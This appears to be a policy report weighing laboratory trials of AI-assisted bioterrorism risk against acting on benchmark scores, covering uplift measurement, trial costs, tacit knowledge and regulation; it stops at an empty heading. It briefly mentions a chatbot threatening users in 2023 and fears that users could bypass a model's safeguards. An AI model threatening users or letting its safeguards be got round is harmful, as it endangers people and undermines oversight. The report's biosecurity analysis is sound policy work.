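# Laboratory trials of AI-assisted bioterrorism risk: what they cost policymakers and what it costs to act without them

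## What wet-lab trials measure and which decisions depend on them

Bioterrorism is the deliberate use of a disease-causing organism or a biological toxin to harm people. Successful attacks are very rare. The deadliest in modern American history, the letter attacks of 2001, killed five people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives the common explanation that people who want to carry out such an attack seldom have the biological training and resources to do it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could give untrained people some of the help that an expert would. A few groups of researchers have begun to test this in wet labs, which are laboratories where people handle real biological material rather than work on a computer.

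The experiments bear on a decision that companies and officials have faced since early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities. As Luca Righetti writes for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, it remained unclear what such scores meant in the laboratory, and in particular whether someone with no experience could use the model to do work they could not otherwise do.

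Suppose an official must decide what the developer has to do before releasing such a model. Safeguards such as refusals, filters on the model's answers and restricted access limit misuse, but they can take months to build, and METR notes that they also turn away some scientists with legitimate questions. They are mostly a burden if the model gives an attacker no help, but many people could die without them if the help is real. The official can pay for a laboratory experiment and wait for the result, act on the test score alone, or act on the score while the experiment runs.

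### Three kinds of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score a model without laboratory work. The best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, it has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong, on which experts averaged 22% and the latest models, as of May 2026, scored between 55% and 61%. Experts probably scored low partly because they had to pick out every correct statement from a list. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from an AI developer, gives a similar expert score of 21.1% for the questions that need no images. It describes the test as a measure of practical virology knowledge that leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

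A benchmark measures how well a model answers a well-made question, with no human user involved. Specialists write the questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* points out that if a model does badly even when testers have tried hard to get its best work, there is some reason to rule the danger out. Developers used to rely on that reasoning, but it no longer applied once models outscored experts.

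A text-based uplift study measures how much AI improves people's written answers or plans. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. They also beat experts who worked without AI on three of the four benchmarks for which the researchers had expert scores. Yet the models often did better alone than when novices used them, so a model's own score can overstate what its users will achieve. The score can also understate what users will achieve, because a user can question several models for hours, while a benchmark usually takes a single reply.

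All of this was done on a computer, but laboratory work also draws on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* gives the example of pipetting, a routine way of moving small amounts of liquid, which students sometimes attempt more than 50 times before it works. AI makes a great deal of difference if the hard part of an attack is finding instructions, but less if it is carrying them out.

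A wet-lab trial measures uplift, meaning how much AI improves people's performance, on hands-on laboratory tasks. The best trials randomly assign people to use AI or the internet only. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which ten employees with no wet-lab experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. During the preparations, an early version of the AI set-up repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none, a kind of failure that a written test could easily miss.

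Every side in this dispute cites a much larger trial. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks that model the making of a virus. About half could use AI and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 of the 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

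Even a trial this large leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and materials, and split the work into separate tasks. SecureBio still ranks laboratory uplift studies above benchmarks and theoretical arguments as evidence, and below only a real attack or a near miss. An attack might not settle the matter either, because investigators would have to show that the attacker would have failed without AI.

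### How a trial measures uplift

"Uplift" has several meanings in this field. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that RAND, an American research institute, uses the word for any gain in human performance from AI. The British government's AI institute uses it in connection with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another. Here it means how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the internet alone.

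There are two ways to express it, and they can give very different impressions. In this invented example, 100 people try each task with only the internet, and another 100 try it with both the internet and AI.

| Task | Succeed with internet only | Succeed with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 | 2 | 1 percentage point | 2.0 |
| Medium | 10 | 20 | 10 percentage points | 2.0 |
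| Easy | 60 | 70 | 10 percentage points | 1.2 |

AI doubles success on both the hard and the medium task, but it adds one capable person per hundred on the hard task and ten on the medium one. It also adds ten on the easy task, where the ratio looks trivial. An official who worries about how many people could do something dangerous needs to know the increase per hundred people and roughly how many people might try. A ratio without the starting rate gives little information about either.

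The comparison group has the internet because a real beginner would have it too. If the group had nothing, the measured effect of AI would include the help people already get from videos, textbooks and published methods. Keeping AI out of the comparison group takes some effort because search engines now show AI answers above their results. Zhang and colleagues had that group use a search tab that omits those answers.

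Random assignment makes the two groups similar, apart from differences due to chance. If volunteers chose their own group, those who chose AI might be keener or better with computers, and researchers couldn't separate the effect of these traits from the effect of the model.

In a small trial those chance differences can be large. At Los Alamos, three of the five people with AI finished the experiment at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have finished in either group, a random split of the ten would still put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter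 limit of 0.5% for new claims about AI.

A null result is one that shows no statistically significant difference between the groups. It may mean that AI made no difference, or that the trial was too small to detect the difference it made. Which explanation is more plausible depends on statistical power, the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If AI doubles the success rate on the medium task in the table from 10% to 20%, a trial with 100 people in each group has only about an even chance of a significant result at the 5% level. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 200 people in each group. For the hard task, where doubling means going from 1% to 2%, it takes about 2,300 in each group. Rare success is a serious difficulty for these trials because most beginners fail at the tasks that matter most for security.

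Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that laboratory uplift studies should mostly stop aiming for statistical significance and instead record in detail where people get stuck and what the AI does for them. This is good advice for a ten-person pilot, but it is less useful to an official who needs to know how large the effect is, because a description of ten people cannot show that.

Participants' expertise matters as much as their number. A novice is a person with almost no laboratory experience, and an expert is one with advanced training in the relevant biology. An expert can spot and discard a bad suggestion, while a novice may follow it for a week, so results for one group do not carry over to the other.

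### Why trials use harmless stand-ins

No responsible trial asks volunteers to make a dangerous organism. Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first among their criteria for choosing a task. The task must involve no hazardous material, and no likely mistake may create any. Making parts of a real weapon to prove that AI helps would also probably breach an international treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times. According to the same article, a team at Microsoft designed altered DNA sequences on a computer to test how well suppliers screen their orders. The team made none of them, after being warned that others might mistake the work for weapons development.

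So researchers choose a harmless task that calls for similar skills. Active Site used a virus that cannot replicate naturally. Researchers must then infer the real danger from how people do on the substitute task, and they can err in either direction. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that its virus is generally considered simpler to build than at least one that causes disease. People who fail at the simpler task would presumably fail at a harder one under the same conditions, but success doesn't show that they could do the harder one. Conditions outside the trial may also differ, since a determined person could have more than eight weeks and might learn to use the models better than the paid volunteers did. Righetti, who helped run the trial, thinks nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside them.

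### Who decides what

Developers decide when to release a model and with which safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards as a precaution because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a higher risk than expected. But anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, so its release cannot be undone, and a trial can inform the decision to release it only if the results arrive beforehand.

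Government institutes decide which tests to run and what to tell ministers and developers about the results. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, calls Britain's AI Security Institute the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating the most advanced models. The government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The same package creates an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. According to the government statement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster, which is different work from measuring uplift.

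Legislators decide what duties developers have, and they can tie a duty to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Many existing thresholds refer to an increase in human capabilities without making clear what the increase is measured against, so a trial result may not show whether a model has crossed one.

Funders decide which trials happen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, paid for the Active Site trial with two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool money for further trials or government institutes could run them.

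A trial is useful to a decision-maker only if its result could change the decision. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if someone runs a test first. That value is zero for an official who would demand the same safeguards whatever the trial found, however good the science. It may be large if the official would add or drop a costly requirement depending on the result, but the official then has to weigh it against the harm that could occur while waiting.

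People who know this evidence well still disagree about what the official should do. Opponents of waiting, among them Jasper Götting of SecureBio, argue that governments and companies must act on uncertain evidence because a missed danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. Those who want experiments first say that policymakers need data on what stops an attacker. They can cite Olvera's argument in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that help with planning leaves most of the physical work as difficult as before. Righetti proposes acting in stages, with trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks and safeguards ready before any trial shows an urgent need for them.

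## The case against waiting: trials are too slow, too costly and too narrow

People who argue against waiting for wet-lab trials mostly accept that the trials are good evidence. They object that the results arrive late, cover one kind of user, and concern models that companies have already replaced. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), who work at the benchmark developer SecureBio, call uplift studies "expensive, slow, and ethically constrained" in *BioTIER* and conclude that such studies cannot replace tests that researchers can run on every model. They also want more laboratory work to check the written tests, so they don't object to running trials, only to making other decisions depend on them.

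### How long an official would wait

Active Site ran the only large trial so far, so its schedule is the best guide to how long one takes. Righetti, in his essay for METR, says that four people focused on it for over a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit the participants. The laboratory work was a small part of the wait. Its 39 four-hour sessions ran for eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results 180 days later, on 18 February 2026.

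A security review took up some of the time after August. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* had announced that an independent board of biosafety and national-security experts would read the results before publication, and that this review would set the release date. It is unclear how much of the six months went to the review and how much to ordinary analysis. A government that paid for a trial could probably shorten this wait for itself by reading the results in private.

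Righetti counts four new frontier models launched while the trial ran. Participants, who could use only models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, got access to two of them. GPT-5 was available for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. The result therefore mostly reflects models already available in June 2025.

The developer Anthropic, which supported the trial, made the same complaint six days after the trial was published, writing that such studies "take long enough that more powerful models are available by the time they're completed" (Anthropic, 2026). The company says it is in a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the results do not show that the risk is high either.

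Anthropic's experience is probably the best practical example that opponents of waiting have. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the company's current safety policy, describes it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic turned on its stronger safeguards in May 2025. More than nine months and one well-resourced trial later, he writes, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that had waited for a trial to settle the matter would still not have turned on its safeguards.

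A trial before every release looks impossible at present. According to Righetti, companies usually have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned launch. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, also accepts that very long studies may not be feasible before release.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a study that does fit the schedule. Reflection, which developed Beam, ran a small text-based uplift study in which novices wrote plans using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The company concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but it also reported that the sample was small and had a significant outlier, so the data cannot really support so firm a conclusion. Reflection's wet-lab trials, which are for more capable models, are at an early stage.

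How much a trial's delay matters depends on what it finds. If an older model gives novices a lot of help, newer ones without safeguards probably give at least as much, so an official can still act on a late result. A null result becomes less useful with time because a better model may help novices even if the old one did not. The objection that trials are too slow is therefore strongest against an official who is waiting for reassurance. Some findings also remain useful after the tested models are outdated. Righetti points out that Active Site measured how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement, and later trials can use that figure.

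### Whether trials cost too much

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti thinks cost is less of a barrier than people assume. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research tasks such as searching the literature and reading figures, cost $2.9 million. He adds that most of a trial's costs are fixed.

His comparison favours trials less than it first appears to. The trial cost about two-thirds as much as LAB-Bench but almost five times as much as the virology test. The virology test is the closer match, because Marshall and colleagues describe LAB-Bench as a measure of scientific usefulness rather than of risk alone.

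Researchers can also rerun a benchmark at little cost. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tasks for AI agents, favors fully automated scoring over human scoring because it lets researchers test many models and vary the settings. A second trial would need new participants. Those in Active Site's trial attended an average of 37 sessions each, for a total of more than 22,000 paid hours.

Righetti replies that models now beat most benchmarks within months, so a fair comparison would spread the price of each benchmark over its short useful life. This helps his case only against expensive benchmarks. If Active Site ran one trial a year at the same price, a benchmark as cheap as the virology test would cost as much only if developers replaced it about every two and a half months. One as expensive as LAB-Bench would cost as much if they replaced it every 18 months. The argument also applies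 to trials, because their null results go out of date too. A benchmark that models have beaten can no longer rule out danger, but it can still show whether one model is better than another.

Righetti says that once a team has recruited its participants, giving them another model to use is straightforward. That is true if participants can choose freely among several models, as they could in this trial, but researchers could not then tell how much each model helped. To measure that, they would need a separate group for each model, and a third group the same size as each of the first two would have added about 75 people.

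Even so, cost is the weakest of the three complaints about trials, because $1.9 million is little money for a government. According to Eastern Eye, Britain has promised its AI Security Institute an extra £120 million. That would pay for dozens of such trials, though the money is for the institute's testing and research in general. Few people state the cost objection as openly as Marshall and colleagues, and it is hard to find an official who does.

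### The shortage of people to run them

Righetti thinks the real shortage is of skilled staff, especially people who are good at operations. The trial that Hong and colleagues describe took a lot of operational work. The team had to keep AI tools off the comparison group's devices and network for eight weeks. It ran a morning and an afternoon session each day, with the two groups in separate rooms. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed them together so the staff who judged them could not tell which group had produced which. On the second day, the team had to relax the standard for moving on from the first task because so few people were meeting it.

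Righetti mentions other problems the next team will have to solve, including teaching novices to get more out of the models and searching hundreds of pages for the places where a model gave bad advice.

Money alone will not produce such teams quickly. Four launches in eight weeks is a rate of 26 a year, but Active Site's team needed more than a year for one trial. A law requiring a trial before each launch would therefore stop most launches or lead to badly run trials. Righetti instead wants regular trials that each cover several models, and he expects later ones to go faster because the methods now exist.

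### What one trial leaves untested

Active Site tested novices. Four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They could spend at most 156 hours in the laboratory and were not allowed to study the tasks at home or message anyone for help. An attacker would not have to follow those rules, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as an estimate of the worst case.

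Other users may gain different things from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, separates lone individuals, organised groups, insiders and states. A lone individual mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, but still has to do the physical work. An organised group can pool its members' skills and equipment, which makes the same information more useful. Insiders pose a separate problem because they can get round checks on who is using a model. States are already capable, so they may gain least in relative terms, but a small improvement could matter more in their hands. The review recommends reporting uplift separately for each group, which a trial of novices cannot do.

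Some evidence suggests that novices are not the only users to worry about. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that Anthropic disclosed five cases, found between December and August, in which people used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses to study them. Anthropic associated the cases with "state actors of concern" and said they were not evidence of an imminent threat. Intent is hard to establish in such cases, and the only account comes from the company, so we can infer little from them about the likelihood of an attack. But they suggest that some of the users who most worry a developer are trained scientists, whom the Active Site trial excluded.

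The obvious remedy is to run trials with experts as well. Righetti favours this but expects such trials to be substantially harder, starting with recruitment. Few specialists can give up a summer for hourly pay, as students will. If the specialists work in teams, each team counts as a single result, so a trial with 20 teams of four in each of two groups would need 160 specialists to yield only 40 results.

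Success is also harder to judge. Active Site could check each participant's work against a known answer, for example by comparing assembled DNA with the sequence the participant was supposed to produce, but a novel design has no known answer. The surest way to find out whether it works is to build it, and building a dangerous design would create the hazard the researchers want to prevent. They could instead ask judges to rate the designs on paper, but that would make the trial a text-based uplift study.

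This also makes ethical oversight more demanding. A novice who succeeds with a harmless virus has produced nothing an attacker could use, but a team of experts that succeeds at something new may leave behind a design that is itself dangerous. Somebody has to decide beforehand who may see it, where to keep it and when to stop the experiment. Reviewers must also consider the participants' safety, since *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that hands-on work can carry a higher risk of injury.

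The standard, which draws on interviews with people who have run uplift studies, describes another limitation that also affects novice trials. Several techniques may achieve the same result, but a laboratory may be able to afford the equipment for only one. A participant who would have succeeded with a different technique then counts as a failure.

Righetti believes that researchers can overcome these difficulties, and he wants them to start piloting expert trials now. He also thinks the novice trial has lessons for other threats, because models that score well on benchmarks in one field tend to score well in others. But those benchmarks measure written answers, and the novice trial itself showed that written answers can be a poor guide to results in the laboratory. Expert trials have barely begun, so officials who want evidence about expert teams will have to wait for it.

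### Whether demands for evidence delay regulation

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) extends the argument beyond biology. It responds to politicians and researchers who want strong evidence before governments regulate AI. When California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a state AI safety bill, he said that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

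Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but they object that the evidence available at any time is a biased sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. An unprecedented disaster produces no data until it happens, and the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew. If lawmakers insist on proof before requiring companies to disclose more, that proof becomes harder to get.

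The paper also accuses industry of using calls for more research to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies did later. Its nearest AI example is a 2024 article that called for a high standard of evidence before governments make major policy commitments. Five of the article's seventeen authors, including a vice-president at Meta, did not disclose their company ties in it. In a note added later, the authors say that some of them have unlisted affiliations, but they don't name the companies. These ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

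Parts of this fit the dispute over bioterrorism well. Attacks are so rare that there is almost no record to learn from, and industry pays for much of the research. The Frontier Model Forum supported both the Virology Capabilities Test and the Active Site trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised the trial's publication.

According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers also registered their main outcome before the trial began and their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group, so it would have been hard to manipulate the result. Industry money could more easily influence which questions researchers study, although nothing suggests it did here.

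Other parts of the argument fit badly. Casper and colleagues expect hard-to-measure dangers to get too little attention. But in this field the easy measurements, benchmarks, have made the danger look greater, while the difficult laboratory trial made it look smaller. The tobacco comparison also fits poorly with what developers did. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards before the trial began and says it has kept improving them since.

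For an official, the most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues concede that limited scientific understanding can be "a legitimate (but not necessarily decisive) argument" for postponing substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these cost less and produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures, including registering advanced models, commissioning independent risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

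Casper and colleagues also answer two likely objections. The first is that the measures would burden developers. They reply that the leading companies have already promised to do some of the most demanding ones. The second is that the information would lead to stricter laws later. They say this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

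By their count, in February 2025 Britain and the United States each had only one of the 15 measures fully in place, a government AI institute. Some governments have acted since. Anthropic cites laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice as signs that governments are starting to make developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

In biology, the distinction between process and substantive rules supports only part of the case against waiting. A duty to let outsiders test a model, or to report what a wet-lab trial found, is a process rule, and officials have little reason to delay it. Duties to block certain answers or to keep a model's files from the public are substantive. The dispute centres on these more burdensome measures, and Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to hold back on them.

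### Planning for models that keep improving

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* is more specific about what governments should do in the meantime. The title refers to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic first gave it to selected companies and government agencies so they could fix their systems. SecureBio regards this staged release as a success that depended on one company's good behaviour.

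Two months later Anthropic released another model, Fable, to the public, and officials feared that users could bypass its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department has since lifted its restrictions. SecureBio expects a similar scramble when a model becomes dangerous in biology, made harder because nobody has agreed on what would count as dangerous.

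SecureBio bases this forecast on an index that combines several biology benchmarks into one score. The score has risen from one generation of models to the next, although some newer models score lower than their predecessors because they refuse more questions. SecureBio advises that "Policymakers should expect this overall trend to continue, and plan accordingly." It wants the federal government to require independent biological testing of any model it buys or uses, and to give some legal protection to developers who submit to tests and fix what the testers find. It also wants standard tests, so that results can be compared between models and over time. Finally, it proposes keeping advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default.

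The forecast is reasonable for benchmark scores, but it leaves open how much a higher score matters in a laboratory. One reader commenting under the essay asks how anyone would prove that a higher-scoring model makes a non-expert more dangerous there. SecureBio acknowledges part of the problem, noting that a model can attack software directly, whereas in biology a person still has to do the physical work. A rising index is a good reason to prepare, although it does not reliably show when the danger will arrive. Independent testing and standard tests would be worth having even if the danger never arrived. Restricting access would affect many legitimate users immediately, so the case for it depends much more on the danger being real.

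That third proposal would have smaller drawbacks if safeguards could be precise. Marshall and colleagues designed their benchmark around the idea of blocking a tiny fraction of biology and leaving the rest open. It has 542 prompts in three sets: a narrow, highest-risk set that models should refuse for all general users, a second set that verified scientists should be able to use, and a third that models should always answer. For an ordinary user, a model should refuse 398 of the prompts and answer the other 144. If developers can make safeguards this precise, a false alarm does fairly little harm to science, and acting before the trials are finished becomes much easier to justify. However, fifteen specialists wrote the prompts, and a model that sorts them correctly might still turn away researchers whose everyday questions look different.

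## The case for experiments first: policy needs data on what stops bioterrorists

People who want experiments first worry that governments will restrict AI without knowing whether it weakens any of the obstacles that now stop bioterrorists. A would-be attacker has to want to use a disease rather than a bomb, get into a laboratory, organise the work, hide it and do it competently. A benchmark measures at most part of that competence. If AI mainly helps with something that was never an obstacle, restricting it turns scientists away without protecting anyone.

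Someone can hold this view and still think the danger is real. A government that plans burdensome rules should first find out how much AI would help a bioterrorist, and it should pay for the experiments rather than wait for evidence.

### Why attacks are rare

Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. She interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who think disease is both hard to make and a bad weapon. Attackers cannot choose when it spreads or whom it infects, and they cannot vaccinate their own side without revealing the plan. Someone who wants to harm people for a purpose will nearly always do better with a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack. AI makes those attacks easier too, so Olvera thinks it has not yet changed the comparison much.

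This reasoning works for attackers who weigh the pros and cons. It is less reassuring about a group like Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with an estimated $1 billion and a staff that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult tried a biological attack anyway, spraying what it believed was a deadly bacterium from a rooftop, but harmed nobody. Olvera attributes the failure to mistakes the cult's specialists made at several stages because they had no experience with those particular steps. In a comment under her essay, a reader who has worked with DNA objected that the cult was freakishly incompetent and that other groups might not be, a question one failed attack can't settle.

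Access to a laboratory is another barrier, but nobody knows how many people are already past it. Two experts gave Olvera rough estimates of how many Americans could misuse a virus's genetic code. One put the number at 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and more if he counted private companies, while the other put it at 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one technical step is and whether colleagues would notice the work. Officials can't rely on either number when the two differ roughly a hundredfold, but an experiment could measure some of what the experts disagree about.

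Motive may matter more than skill or access. According to Transformer, the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the outlet that having the skills doesn't necessarily make people want to use a biological weapon.

The PhD figure shows that few skilled people want to attack, but it doesn't measure how many unskilled people do, and they are the ones AI might equip. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears there could be many of them. Attacks could be rare because hardly anyone has the motive, in which case AI changes little, or because most people with the motive can't act on it, in which case AI could change a lot.

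The record is also too short to rule out a serious risk. No bioterrorist has caused mass deaths in the past 40 years or so. If the chance of such an attack had been 7% every year, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 40 years without one. An annual risk of 2% or 3% would easily fit the record, and most governments would consider that alarming. Almost all of those years came before useful chatbots. Olvera accepts that the past may be a poor guide, and says automated laboratories and people with lives wrecked by economic upheaval could change the odds.

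### The odds of completing every step

Olvera also argues from probability. Making a biological weapon takes several steps, all of which have to work. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. Even if an AI model helps with some of the steps, she argues, the overall odds remain extremely low because so many others are still difficult.

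The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has measured. Each row below changes one or two of them.

| Assumption | Chance that all seven steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 50% at each step, one try | 0.8% |
| AI makes one step certain, the rest stay at 50% | 1.6% |
| AI raises every step from 50% to 60% | 2.8% |
| 50% at each step, up to three independent tries | 39% |
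| Half the people have a 90% chance at each step, half have 10% | 24% on average |
| One step has a 1% chance, the rest have 50% | 0.02% |
| One step has a 1% chance, AI raises the rest to 60% | 0.05% |

Olvera is right that a great deal of help with one step doesn't achieve much, since even making that step certain only doubles a very small chance of success. But a little help with every step compounds. Raising the chance of success at each of seven steps from 50% to 60% multiplies the overall chance by about 3.6. That chance is still small, but an official also has to consider how many people will try. A hundred serious attempts would produce about one success at the lower rate and about three at the higher one, and each success could kill many people.

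The calculation also assumes only one try at each step, but a person who fails can usually try again. With three tries at each step, the chance of getting through a step rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the chance of getting through all seven rises to 39%. These figures are probably too high. Olvera notes that biological materials spoil, checking each stage takes time and carries its own risks, and people may discover a failure only several steps later. Repeated tries also help less if a beginner keeps making the same mistake.

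This is where an AI model could help most, by identifying the beginner's mistake. But Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who has interviewed people from Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that anyone who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. To find out whether models turn repeated failure into progress, researchers have to watch people work.

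Multiplying the seven chances together also assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next. But someone who is careful and well trained will tend to do well at every step. If half of the people had a 90% chance at each step and the other half had 10%, the average at the first step would still be 50%, but about 24% would complete all seven. A group can do better still by giving each step to whoever is best at it.

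The argument is much stronger if one step is nearly impossible for novices. If a step has a 1% chance of success and AI can't improve it, the overall chance of success can't exceed 1%, however much AI helps with the other steps. Olvera may believe that several steps are nearly impossible for novices. But that is a claim about laboratory work, and her 50% figure is only an illustration, so the multiplication argument is a better reason to run experiments than to assume the answer.

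### Whether tacit knowledge keeps novices out

If there is a step AI can't help with, practitioners would look for it among those that require tacit knowledge. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. The newspaper adds that textbooks alone can't teach someone why a delicate experiment failed, although AI models now help with that.

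Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly under that person's supervision. Instructions have been published for decades, so she thinks finding them faster removes little of the difficulty. She also worries that tests of a model's knowledge would give no warning when AI starts to supply practical skill.

Some specialists who share her view of expertise disagree with her about who is dangerous. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says AI amplifies existing expertise but does not remove the need for it, according to enikos.gr's *MI5*, a Greek report of an analysis in the Guardian. She is therefore most concerned today about organisations and states that already have experienced scientists and secure laboratories. If she is right, a trial in which novices fail offers little reassurance, and policymakers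 most need trials with experts.

In October 2026, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak replied to the tacit knowledge argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They object that people use the term for skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure in order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that no document covers takes years, and they agree that this judgement is a real barrier for novices. They argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only the basic skills, so biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience to keep people safe.

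Much of their case rests on the team's combined laboratory experience of about 60 years and on counts of people. They cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022, the 7,500 students who enter a yearly competition to engineer living systems, and amateurs who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. These figures show that ordinary people can learn to work in a laboratory. But most students have courses, equipment and somebody to ask, so the figures are much weaker evidence about a person who is learning alone and in secret. The estimates of learning times are plausible expert judgements, but other people with decades of laboratory experience told Olvera something quite different.

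Neither side can settle this from experience, and the one large experiment only partly helps. In the Active Site trial, 9 of the 153 novices completed the core tasks in eight weeks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few weeks of practice are enough, at least when someone has to do several tasks in sequence. Olvera reads the trial as support for her view. But Homeland Security Newswire reports that SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some novices instructions that an expert had checked. If those novices still failed, a lack of practical skill would be the more likely reason.

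Each side's view of skill also complicates its view of AI. If beginners can easily learn the basics from existing courses and videos, then AI can't add much by teaching them. The danger would have existed before chatbots, and attacks have probably been rare because people lacked motive or access, not basic skill. If Olvera is right that skill has been a strong barrier, then an AI system that could teach it would remove that protection. She expects that cameras, robots and automated laboratories could eventually do this, though she doesn't think they do today.

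SecureBio's argument is stronger on the practical question. Even if inexperience is a strong barrier now, officials can't strengthen it and may not notice it weakening. They can influence who buys synthetic DNA or who has access to a model. That is a reason not to depend on inexperience, but it doesn't show which restrictions on AI would do more good than harm.

### An early review of the evidence

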